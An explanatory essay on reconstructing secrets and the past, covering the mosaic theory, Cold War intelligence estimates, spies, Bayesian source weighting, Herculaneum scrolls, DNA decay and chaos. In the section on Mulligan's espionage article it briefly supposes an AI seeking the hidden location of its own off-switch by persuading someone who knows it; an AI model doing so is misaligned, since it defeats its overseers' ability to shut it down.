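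In 1978 Howard Morland, a former air force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses, set out to learn how the hydrogen bomb worked. He wanted to show that the government's secrecy about it mostly stifled debate. He read encyclopedias and official publications, toured weapons factories with permission, and watched how people in the industry reacted to his guesses. When *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, prepared to print his article in March 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop it. The government dropped its case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue.

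Morland had the general principle broadly right, though he soon published a correction. He did not have the measurements, materials data and calculations that a weapons programme needs, and which states have spent years and fortunes obtaining. He relied partly on reading and partly on elicitation, getting people to reveal information in conversation. Government officials provided the best check on his conclusions when they swore in court that the article contained secret data, repeating the mistake RAND had made with Alchian's memo. Before that, readers would have had little reason to believe him over any other amateur.

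### The mosaic theory in court

American agencies use the mosaic effect as a legal argument for withholding records. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but an agency may refuse to release even a harmless-looking one on the ground that an enemy could combine it with others. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1985, in *CIA v. Sims*, writing that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view. The appeals judge Stephen Williams recalled in a later opinion that the FBI had run a test, called Operation Mosaic, of what people could do with the records it released. Agencies have used the argument more often since September 2001, according to Just Security.

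*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) notes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument for withholding something. David Pozen, then a law student, had attacked that argument in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted that fragments can reveal a secret when combined, but objected that courts let agencies make the claim in a form nobody could disprove. An agency need not identify the other fragments, show that any adversary has them, or describe what they would reveal together, since that description would disclose the secret. Any document might be the missing piece of some mosaic, so the theory can justify withholding anything.

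AI makes the factual half of the argument more credible. Withholding a list because someone might cross-reference it with a million others used to sound paranoid. In February 2025 the CIA sent the White House an unclassified email with the first names and last initials of everyone it had hired in two years. Fredman (2025), in *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries*, explains that former officers were alarmed because a foreign service could match the names with university records, flight bookings and social media. Results from Lermen and colleagues suggest that such matching now costs a few dollars a person. Just Security reports that Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar argument about data the government itself buys, warning that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life.

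Pozen's objection still holds, because a judge cannot check the threat even if it is more plausible. AI could help with this too. An agency could give a model everything already public and ask it for the secret, then add the disputed document and see whether the answer improves. A judge could review the results in private. The test would miss any fragments that only the adversary holds, but its results could count against an agency's claim.

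### When the fragments are not enough

Somebody may have planted a fragment. In 1942, Midway falsely reported that its water plant had broken, and the Japanese listeners who passed the report on gave away the target of the attack. True fragments can be planted too. Kent describes a US official revealing the secret American estimate of Soviet missile numbers at an open meeting so that Moscow would hear it. An analyst who relies on published material sees what others chose to publish, and combining more of it helps only if some of it comes from a source the deceiver does not control.

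Public fragments often fit several explanations equally well. The gap Flyorov noticed in the journals would have looked similar if American physicists had abandoned fission to work on radar, as many of them did. As with a short ciphertext, you need another fragment to choose between the explanations reliably.

Sometimes there are no fragments to piece together. In 1948 American and British intelligence pooled everything they had on Soviet biological and chemical weapons. Kent writes that the joint effort produced a single sentence, to the effect that virtually nothing was known. The Yale group later used library books to fill 81 pages on the American equivalents.

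## Secrets obtained by spies, defectors and reconnaissance

When published sources run out, governments send spies, aircraft and satellites. The United States has declassified many of its Cold War estimates, so readers can compare what capable analysts concluded with what access later revealed.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In February 1960, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961 and 250 to 350 in mid-1962. The estimate is published in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

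Nobody had counted these missiles, so the agencies assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough to deter or pre-empt an American attack, and worked out roughly how many that would take. By August 1960 they still could not identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range, according to the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The Army's intelligence chief argued that the failure to find more sites was evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The other agencies reasonably replied that U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and that the flights had stopped in May, when the Soviets shot one down.

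The estimates for mid-1961 fell as the date approached:

| Date of estimate | Main figure for ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Air Force 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | Army and Navy 50, Air Force 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | From "a few" to 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Air Force about 50 |

The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

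The last drop followed the first good satellite photographs. Corona satellites released their film in parachuted capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. Film from the first capsule, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and missions in the summer of 1961 photographed missile sites. Censors have blacked out the sources in the September estimate, the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, but Gresham, a military writer, credits Corona and other new sources with making such estimates credible. The true number of launchers was probably about six.

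US intelligence agencies were right that the Soviet Union could build hundreds of ICBMs. They did not know that Soviet leaders had found their first model too cumbersome and had chosen to wait for a better one, while boasting as if they had plenty. The CIA's acting director explained this to the White House on 6 September 1961 (Cabell, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*).

The new evidence did not end the argument, because it covered only a little over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Analysts had to judge what the rest contained, and the Air Force still thought there were about 50 launchers. Two of the five confirmed or possible ICBM sites were in places nobody had suspected. The agencies' reasoning had worked much better for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. Their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for those missiles hardly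 changed.

### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began carrying large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. US intelligence agencies concluded on 19 September that the equipment was meant to defend Fidel Castro's government. They considered whether the Soviet Union might also install medium-range nuclear missiles, and judged that this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites on the island.

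Sherman Kent, who had read the Yale study for the CIA, ran the board that produced the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he argued that the reasoning had been sound. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Putting missiles there would therefore be a blunder, and "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles two weeks later, Kent felt that events had confirmed the board's view of how the United States would react.

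Kent also defended the board's handling of the evidence. People in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand reports in six months. Looking back, the CIA's inspector general found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have caused alarm, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

Kent's defence works better for a mystery than for a secret, a distinction he drew himself. He stressed that no method can reliably predict a foreign government's actions. But Khrushchev had decided months earlier, and the first missiles had reached Cuba on 8 September, so the board was using an argument about motives to settle a question that a photograph could answer.

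In *The Perils of Analysis*, another article in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) also finds a flaw in the argument. The board assumed that Khrushchev understood the American mood, and apparently never tested this. It also seems not to have considered that he might expect to get the missiles working before the Americans found them, when attacking would be too dangerous. The criticism is fair, but considering more possibilities would not have shown the board which was true.

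The CIA's director, John McCone, guessed correctly, arguing from August onward that the Soviets would take the risk. A cable of 20 September, apparently his, suggested that a base in Cuba would give Moscow such a good bargaining position that it "might take an unexpected risk" (the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*). McCone had much the same information as Kent, so reasoning could produce the right hypothesis, but it could not persuade many people. A hypothesis can still help in deciding where to point a camera, but for more than five weeks before 14 October, the administration kept U-2s away from the area of the sites because it feared losing another plane.

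Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, spied for Britain and the United States from April 1961 until his arrest in October 1962. He reported that the Soviet ICBM programme was in trouble, but this contradicted so much of what analysts believed that it had little immediate effect, according to Weapons and Warfare. The analysts were also still unsure whether to trust him.

People disagree about how much Penkovsky helped over Cuba. The CIA historian Ben Fischer, quoted in SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, says his only contribution was an operating manual for the SS-4, one of the missiles the Soviets sent. Ray Cline, who headed the CIA's analysts at the time, called Penkovsky's material vital because it let them follow the work on the missile sites hour by hour (Duns, in *The Slow Drip Of History*). Both could be right, because Penkovsky knew nothing of the plan to put missiles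 in Cuba, but someone with the manual could learn much more from the photographs.

The photographs also left important gaps. The Americans never established during the crisis whether nuclear warheads had reached the island. Warheads had arrived, including some for short-range battlefield weapons. There were also about 42,000 Soviet troops on the island, while the CIA had estimated around 10,000.

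### Fuchs and Tolkachev

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb in Britain and then at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. West's *Top Ten Spies of the Cold War* credits Fuchs with helping the Soviets build the bomb sooner than Western analysts expected.

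Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet bomb project run from very little to about three years. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that he and three other spies had together saved it at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway thought that without espionage the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Some historians think Fuchs made much less difference, because the supply of uranium limited how fast the project could move. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project, suspected the stolen material might be a trick and had his scientists check it, which used up some of the time it saved.

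Most of what Fuchs passed on was physics and engineering, which Soviet scientists could have worked out with their own experiments. They already had their own design, tested in 1951, which was lighter and about twice as powerful. Fuchs's reports, like the key tables that Hans-Thilo Schmidt sold to the French, probably saved work that capable people could have done without them.

*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) reports that Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow institute that designed radars for fighter aircraft, gave the CIA a huge volume of material on Soviet military research over more than seven years. *America’s Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy, 2015) lists research plans, technical designs, weapons manuals and blueprints. American engineers knew the physics of radar as well as their Soviet counterparts did, but they could not deduce which of many workable designs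 the Soviets had picked. After seeing his documents, the US Air Force changed its plans for a $70 million electronics package for one of its fighters.

The CIA nearly missed recruiting Tolkachev because it suspected a KGB trap. He first approached its officers in Moscow in January 1977, and the agency held back for more than a year. A former CIA trainee later betrayed him, and the Soviets executed him in 1986.

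### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Commercial satellites photographed Russian troops gathering near Ukraine in 2021, so anyone could see them. The Intercept (2022) reports that American intelligence found it much harder to determine what Vladimir Putin meant to do with them. But by October 2021, US officials had detailed information on Russia's war plans from inside its political and military leadership, and they started warning their allies.

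Most outside experts disagreed. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed their forecasts and found that they mostly relied on the same argument, that the Russian government would not invade because it had plenty of information showing that an invasion would bring heavy casualties, sanctions and isolation. The French military reasoned the same way, and its chief said afterwards that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost". The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

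Timofeev (2022), who had doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, pointed out three weeks into the war, in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen*, that the sceptics had correctly predicted its consequences. Driedger and Polianskii, who had also thought a full invasion unlikely, believe the experts underestimated how much risk the Russian government would accept and how badly it would misjudge that risk. Kent had made much the same mistake about Khrushchev. Someone who has seen the other side's plans does not need to assume that it will act sensibly.

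But the Americans had to persuade people who had not seen the plans. At first only Britain and the Baltic states fully accepted the warning, according to LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022). The Washington Post, quoted in Lawyers, Guns and Money's *The Road to War* (2022), reported that the French and Germans remembered how sure the Americans had been about Iraq's weapons.

Access to the plans did not remove all uncertainty. In December the White House still believed that Putin had not made a final decision, and the invasion did not come on two of the dates that Western officials had suggested. The Americans also expected Kyiv to fall within days. The head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency later admitted that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. A spy in Moscow could not have corrected this mistake, because the Russians had made it too.

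### False reports believed and true ones rejected

A spy's report is only a claim, and Bayes' theorem gives the weight it deserves:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false).

Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a weapon exists, or odds of 1 to 4. A source then says that it does. If he is nine times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. If he would say so in either case, the odds should stay at 1 to 4, however vivid his story is.

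In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had helped build truck-mounted laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed on about 100 reports from him under the code name Curveball but would not let the CIA question him. American analysts relied on him for nearly everything they believed about these laboratories. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his story to the United Nations as an eyewitness account. After the invasion, searchers found no such laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had made them up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

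The analysts already had a reason to doubt him, because satellite photographs showed a wall blocking the route he said trucks used to enter and leave a building. They supposed the Iraqis had put up the wall to fool the satellites. Explaining away contrary evidence like this lets people keep believing a source whatever the photographs show. Other informants seemed to confirm the story, but the Pentagon's own intelligence agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator, and its warning did not reach the people using his reports.

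In 1941, Joseph Stalin dismissed accurate warnings that Germany was about to attack the Soviet Union. They came from his spies in Berlin and Tokyo and from Winston Churchill. Five days before the invasion, Stalin received a report from a source in the German air ministry that preparations were complete. He wrote on it that this was "not a 'source' but a disinformer".

Stalin had reasons for dismissing the warnings of a German attack. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and wanted the Soviet Union in the war, so Churchill might well have sent a warning whether or not an attack was coming. Several of the predicted dates had already passed. The Germans were spreading the story that their build-up was a bluff to extract concessions, and Stalin did not believe that Hitler would start a second war before finishing the one with Britain. But his suspicion of the British did not justify dismissing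 an officer in Berlin, the German planes photographing Soviet defences, or the three million troops along the border. These sources would not all have been wrong for the same reason. Stalin had far better access to his opponent's secrets than Kent did in 1962, but he still assumed that his opponent would not make a terrible mistake.

### Will AI make human sources more valuable?

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal, Thomas Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make spies more important. Mulligan, a researcher at RAND, used to recruit and run spies as a CIA case officer. He expects AI to make satellite images, intercepted calls and similar material cheap for everyone. A country would then gain little advantage from having them, and more from whatever its rivals could not get. He compares this with betting on horses, where gamblers with statistical models made fortunes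 in the 1980s. Now every serious gambler has a model, so the remaining advantage comes from judgement about things the models miss.

Mulligan thinks AI will leave a "critical residual" that only human sources can obtain. That residual could include data on computers with no outside connection, the intentions of foreign leaders, and off-switches for AI systems, which people would hide from the systems themselves. He thinks human sources could also help sort real information from fake. If a government hid its important phone calls among ten times as many AI-generated fakes, an eavesdropper could record them all without knowing which were real, but an official who had been in the room might know.

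Mulligan's own account of surveillance weakens the case. A security service can already put cameras outside the homes of suspected case officers. With AI it could also search years of stored recordings, recognise everyone an officer passes in the street, and follow the officer with small drones. Mulligan suggests that a memory card glued inside a paper cup and dropped like litter might still work. A service can't inspect every cup in a city, but it can inspect those a suspected officer drops. He concludes that officers will depend more on hiding who they work for, but that is also getting harder because language models can link scattered personal records at little expense.

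If spies become scarcer, each good one will be worth more, and Mulligan accepts that the total supply may fall. His argument is about the value of one more report, so it could hold even if human sources supplied much less intelligence than they do now.

Fabrication is a more serious problem. A spy who has lost access, or never had any, could give a language model the names of colleagues, details of the organisation and his own earlier reports, and get back plausible secrets to sell. Mulligan thinks this may already be happening. In terms of Bayes' theorem, it makes a convincing report more likely when the claim is false. If the source in the earlier example were only one and a half times as likely to report the weapon when it existed as when it did not, his report would raise the probability only from 20% to 27%. Mulligan points out that a message left at a secret drop, unlike an email, at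 least comes from the right person, but that person may still be lying, as Curveball was.

Mulligan suggests using AI to check the spies as well. Drones could confirm that spies work where they claim to. He also cites a model that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Like checks on public fragments, these checks need a source the deceiver does not control. His claim that human sources can establish the truth despite fakes is therefore more convincing when they confirm other evidence than when they are the only evidence.

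The three kinds of information in his residual differ in how far a spy can help. Anyone who can reach an isolated computer can copy the data on it. A spy cannot learn a leader's intention before the leader has formed it, so in December 2021 even a perfect source might have been able to report only that Putin was preparing to invade and had not decided. An AI could not deduce the location of its off-switch if its makers kept every trace of the switch out of its data, but it could try to get the location from someone who knew. Mulligan notes that AI models already rival people at persuasion in some settings.

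## Reconstructing past events that nobody recorded

When nobody recorded an event and everyone who saw it is dead, people can learn about it only from its traces, the physical effects that still exist. Philosophers of science disagree about how often these traces are enough to show what happened.

### The search for a deciding trace

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that events typically leave far more traces than anyone would need to infer that they happened. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, illustrates this with a baseball that breaks a window. The glass scatters widely, and a few pieces are enough to show that a window broke. Someone who wanted to hide a crime would have to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin, and even the light already travelling out into space. They would have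 to remove each trace separately, because removing one leaves the others in place.

Cleland used this to explain how historical scientists can test their ideas without experiments. They think of rival explanations for puzzling traces, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that the rock layer from the end of the dinosaurs' time contained about 30 times the normal level of iridium. This metal is more common deep inside the Earth and in asteroids, so it probably came from volcanoes or an asteroid. Four years later other researchers found quartz in the same layer with a kind of damage that volcanoes do not cause and that occurs only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. This convinced most geologists that an asteroid had hit the Earth, though palaeontologists wanted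 better fossil evidence that it had killed the dinosaurs.

This case is about as favourable as possible, because the impact spread debris over the whole planet. Cleland accepts that traces fade and may disappear, but adds that nobody can ever rule out finding a smoking gun. That is true, but being unable to rule out a discovery gives little reason to expect it.

### How fast traces decay

Sober and Steel (2014) prove in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* that information about the past decays exponentially in a wide range of systems. Each system must have a finite number of states, and its past must affect its future only through its present. It must also be able to get from any state to any other within some fixed time, with a probability that never falls below some minimum.

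For a simple example, take a trait with two equally likely forms that flips from one to the other with probability *p* at each step. After one step it is unchanged with probability 1 − *p* and flipped with probability *p*, so its correlation with the start is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. Each further step multiplies the correlation by the same factor, which gives (1 − 2*p*)^*n* after *n* steps. The chance that the present form matches the original is ½[1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*n*]. If *p* is 1%, the results are:

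| Steps | Correlation with the start | Chance of a match | Information left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% | 0.013 bits |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 50.002% | about a billionth of a bit |

Many weak traces can make up for this if they decayed independently. After 100 steps, a majority vote among about 150 independent traces gives the right answer 95% of the time. After 500 steps, the same accuracy requires about 1.6 billion traces.

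Copies of a single trace do not help in this way. If someone photocopies the trace 150 times after step 100, all the copies agree, but they are still right only 57% of the time. If the copies are instead made at step 90 and then decay separately, comparing them can at best reveal the trace as it was at step 90, which matches the original 58% of the time. This follows from the data-processing inequality, under which processing a trace cannot add information about its source.

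The number of traces can matter more than their age. Sober and Steel point out that the present may contain more information about an ancient ancestor than about a recent one, if the ancient one has more living descendants. They also cite a proof by the mathematician Allan Sly that, for some traits with five or more forms, traces that share part of their history can together provide more information than the same number of independent traces. For traits with two forms that are equally likely to change in either direction, independent traces always provide at least as much.

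Some processes never completely erase evidence of the past. If mutation cannot create new variants, a population that breeds at random eventually has only one form of a trait and keeps it forever. If every animal now has the trait, the evidence favours a past in which 95% had it over one in which 5% did by 19 to 1, however long ago that was. The evidence is weaker if the trait was useful, because natural selection could have spread it even if it was once rare.

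### The colours of the dinosaurs

Derek Turner has been the best-known pessimist in this debate. In *Making Prehistory*, he argues that accepted theories often give scientists reason to think natural processes have destroyed the evidence they want. His example was the colour of dinosaurs, and he predicted in 2005 and 2007 that we would probably never know it.

In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment in feathers, can survive in fossils. Their shape depends on the pigment they contain, which allowed researchers to report by 2010 that *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur, had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Scientists had known of fossil feathers since 1861 but had not thought to look for colour in this way. When Vinther first suggested the idea, "everyone thought I was just going off on a whim", he recalled in The Scientist's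 *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*.

Adrian Currie thinks the debate has put too much weight on how much evidence time has destroyed. In *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, Currie (2020) argues that what scientists can learn also depends on how people produce, keep and manage their data, including data left by earlier researchers. On this view, the contents of an old museum drawer can become more informative without changing. Currie also coined the phrase "methodological omnivory" for historical scientists' willingness to use whatever methods work.

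Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, admits losing the bet but denies that this supports optimism in general. He argues that a few successes don't show that most questions about the past can be answered, just as a few hard cases didn't show that most can't. The colours are still only partly known. One team concluded that the early bird *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, and another that the feathers were lighter with black edges and tips. Turner was unsure whether scientists would ever learn much about the colour of dinosaurs' skin, but in 2017 Caleb Brown and colleagues reported chemical remains of a reddish-brown pigment in the skin of *Borealopelta*, an armoured dinosaur.

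Turner is right that one example cannot settle how much of the past is recoverable. But the episode shows that we can be wrong to judge a fact lost, because that judgement relies on a theory of what decay destroys, and the theory may be mistaken. Correcting the mistake in this case took new observations as well as a good idea, since someone had to examine the feathers under an electron microscope.

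### Could someone read a burned letter?

Physicists sometimes object that information is never lost. In Newton's mechanics, and in quantum mechanics as long as nobody makes a measurement, two different states never develop into the same state. So if someone burns one of two letters, the smoke, ash, heat and light must differ depending on which letter it was. Anyone who knew the exact final state could in principle use the laws to work backwards and recover the text.

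Burning a five-gram sheet of paper produces about 2 × 10^23 molecules of carbon dioxide and water, which drift off and collide with other molecules billions of times a second. To reconstruct what was written on the sheet, a reader would need the position and velocity of each one, along with those of the air molecules they hit and the molecules in the walls that the fire warmed. The reader would also need the light that went out of the window. After an hour that light is farther away than Jupiter and nothing can catch up with it, so somebody would have had to surround the fire with detectors before lighting it.

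Collecting nearly all of this would not be enough. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga considers a woman who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. Running the laws backwards from the exact state of the world at 8:05 makes the egg uncook and leap into its shell, because vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it. But if a few of the pan's molecules are moved slightly first, the disturbance spreads and the waves never form. The egg stays in the pan, so in the calculated past she never cracked it there. A similar error in measuring the smoke would give a past with no letter, rather than a letter with a few smudged words.

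Elga's example also counts against Lewis. At 8:05 the world with the false past contains the same cooked egg and the same memories of cracking it, so traces and the laws of nature do not guarantee that the event happened. Such pasts are so improbable that historians can ignore them, and Cleland allows that traces may make an event very likely rather than certain.

Events much gentler than a fire have the same effect. Dervis Can Vural, a physicist at Notre Dame, points out that it is easy to predict how a sugar cube of known shape will dissolve, but very difficult to work out the shape from a cup of sweet water. A reasoner who has not made the measurements cannot recover the missing information by thinking harder about the few traces in hand, although the physicists may well be right that it still exists somewhere.

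### The Herculaneum scrolls

A document that chars without burning away can be much easier to recover. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon that crumble when anyone tries to unroll them. The ink is still there, but in X-ray images it is almost indistinguishable from the papyrus. In 2023 a competition called the Vesuvius Challenge began offering prizes for finding the ink with AI. By February 2024 contestants had read more than 2,000 characters of one scroll, according to CNN (2024).

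In June 2026 the project announced that it had read everything that survives of another scroll, PHerc. 1667, without opening it. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) describes how the team scanned the scroll with X-rays at the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, traced the rolled sheet through the scan, flattened it by computer and trained models to detect the ink. Specialists then transcribed the Greek. The surviving papyrus is about 1.4 metres long and contains some 22 columns of a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic philosopher.

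The AI might have produced plausible letters that were not in the scroll, so the team scanned the scroll from the 2023 competition again at higher resolution. The new scan showed ink directly, and its letters matched the earlier reading. This is strong evidence that the models had detected real ink. Unlike many of the old ciphers that AI has solved, the scrolls required new measurements before there was anything to decipher.

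People who tried to open the papyrus roll PHerc. 1667 by hand in the 19th century, in 1969 and in the 1980s destroyed its outer layers. The roll was once 19 to 24 cm high, but the remaining core is about 8 cm high and has only the lower parts of the columns. A language model could write convincing Greek to fill the missing lines, but only another ancient copy, or a quotation in another work, could show whether it was right.

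Hundreds of scrolls are still sealed, and the main obstacle to reading many of them may be labour. The methods still need people to guide them, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*. The prize will go to whoever makes another complete scroll readable with at most eight hours of human work.

### How long DNA lasts

DNA is one of the few traces whose rate of decay researchers have measured. In 2012 Morten Allentoft, Michael Bunce and colleagues studied 158 bones of moa, extinct flightless birds from New Zealand. They estimated that at an average ground temperature of 13 °C, half of all 242-letter stretches of DNA would break within 521 years. Shorter stretches last longer because they have fewer places to break. At the same rate, a 30-letter stretch would have a half-life of about 4,200 years. These figures are rough, because age explained less than 40% of the variation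 between bones.

Cold greatly slows the decay of DNA. For a 30-letter stretch at −5 °C, the researchers predicted a half-life of 158,000 years. After two million years, about one stretch in 6,500 would still be intact. An animal's body contains trillions of copies of its DNA, and these decay separately, so even that fraction can be enough to piece a sequence together. In 2022 Kurt Kjær, Eske Willerslev and colleagues reported DNA about two million years old from frozen sediments in northern Greenland, the oldest recovered until then. It included traces of mastodons, reindeer and birch trees.

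The last *Tyrannosaurus* died about 66 million years ago. Even if its remains had been at −5 °C ever since, only about one 30-letter stretch of its DNA in 10^126 would have survived, and the animal had perhaps 10^24. As with the colours, the estimate of decay could be wrong, but the DNA would have to decay about five times more slowly than estimated for even one such stretch to last, and one stretch is far too little to reconstruct a genome.

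### A private conversation in Copenhagen

Speech is far more fragile than ink or DNA. An ordinary voice moves the air by about a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre, and the sound turns into heat within seconds. Unless someone records the words, they survive mostly in the memories of those who heard them.

In September 1941 the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who was working on Germany's uranium project, visited his mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. They talked in private, and nobody took notes. Heisenberg later claimed he had wanted to explore whether physicists could avoid building atomic bombs. The journalist Robert Jungk publicized this account in a book in the 1950s, and later books that only repeated it added no evidence.

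Bohr remembered Heisenberg expecting Germany to win and giving the impression that it was working on atomic weapons. He wrote this in letters to Heisenberg that he never sent, and his family released them in 2002. The letters are a second source, but Bohr wrote them more than 15 years after the meeting, partly in reaction to Jungk's book. Historians still disagree about what Heisenberg said and what he meant by it. An AI could compare everything the two men wrote and perhaps judge better than any historian which account is more likely. But to recover their actual words, it would need a record of the conversation made at the time, and neither man is known to have left one.

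## How far ahead physical systems can be predicted

If someone measures the smoke from a burned letter slightly wrong and runs the laws of physics backwards, the errors grow until the reconstructed past contains no letter. In many systems, which physicists call chaotic, small errors also grow when the laws run forwards. Measurements of a chaotic system stop helping to predict it after a time that depends much more on the system than on the forecaster's intelligence.

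### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A ball moves without friction among three round disks of radius *R* = 2 cm, with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. Suppose the ball's path would pass a distance *b* to one side of a disk's centre. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. A second ball, whose path is a tiny distance *db* to the side of the first, strikes at an angle that differs by *d*θ = *db*/(*R* cos θ). Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so the two leave in directions that differ by 2*d*θ. By the time they have covered the distance *L* to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

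2*L* *d*θ = 2*L* *db*/(*R* cos θ) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) *db* = 5 *db*.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows in 12 bounces to at least 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one of the two balls hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. More thought would not help, because the forecaster already knows the rules, which are simple geometry.

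In a chaotic system, an initial error ε₀ typically grows to about ε₀e^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ measures how fast errors grow. Setting this equal to Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for the time gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

If Δ is as large as the system's normal variation, *T* is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. For pinball, with time counted in bounces, λ is ln 5, or 1.61. Measuring ten times more precisely adds ln 10/λ, or 1.4 bounces, to the horizon, whether the improvement is from 1 mm to 0.1 mm or from 0.001 mm to 0.0001 mm.

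The same formula gives very different horizons for different systems:

| System | Time for a small error to grow tenfold | Approximate horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 1.4 bounces | 12 bounces, from an atom-sized error |
| Weather | 3 to 5 days | 2 weeks |
| Inner planets | 10 million years | 100 million years, from an error of 15 metres |

The figures for the planets come from the French astronomer Jacques Laskar, who showed in 1989 that their orbits are chaotic. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to only 150 metres in 10 million years, but after 100 million years it is as large as the Earth's distance from the Sun. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years about 2,500 times, changing Mercury's orbit by less than a millimetre from one run to the next. In about 1% of the runs, the orbit became so elongated that Mercury could hit Venus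 or the Sun.

### When better measurement stops helping

By this formula, a forecaster with good enough instruments could predict as far ahead as they liked. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz thought the weather was harder to predict than that. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids that obey exact laws are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

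Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in small eddies spreads to eddies twice as large, then to eddies twice as large again. In ordinary turbulence, each halving of the eddies' size divides the time this takes by about 1.6. Suppose, for illustration, that an error needs 24 hours to spread from eddies 500 km across to eddies 1,000 km across. It then needs only 15 hours to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and 9.5 hours from 125 km to 250 km. A forecaster who measures smaller and smaller eddies gains 24 + 15 + 9.5 + 6 + … hours, and this sum never exceeds 65 hours. (Below about a millimetre, viscosity smooths the eddies out and the ordinary formula applies again, but there a tenfold improvement buys only seconds.)

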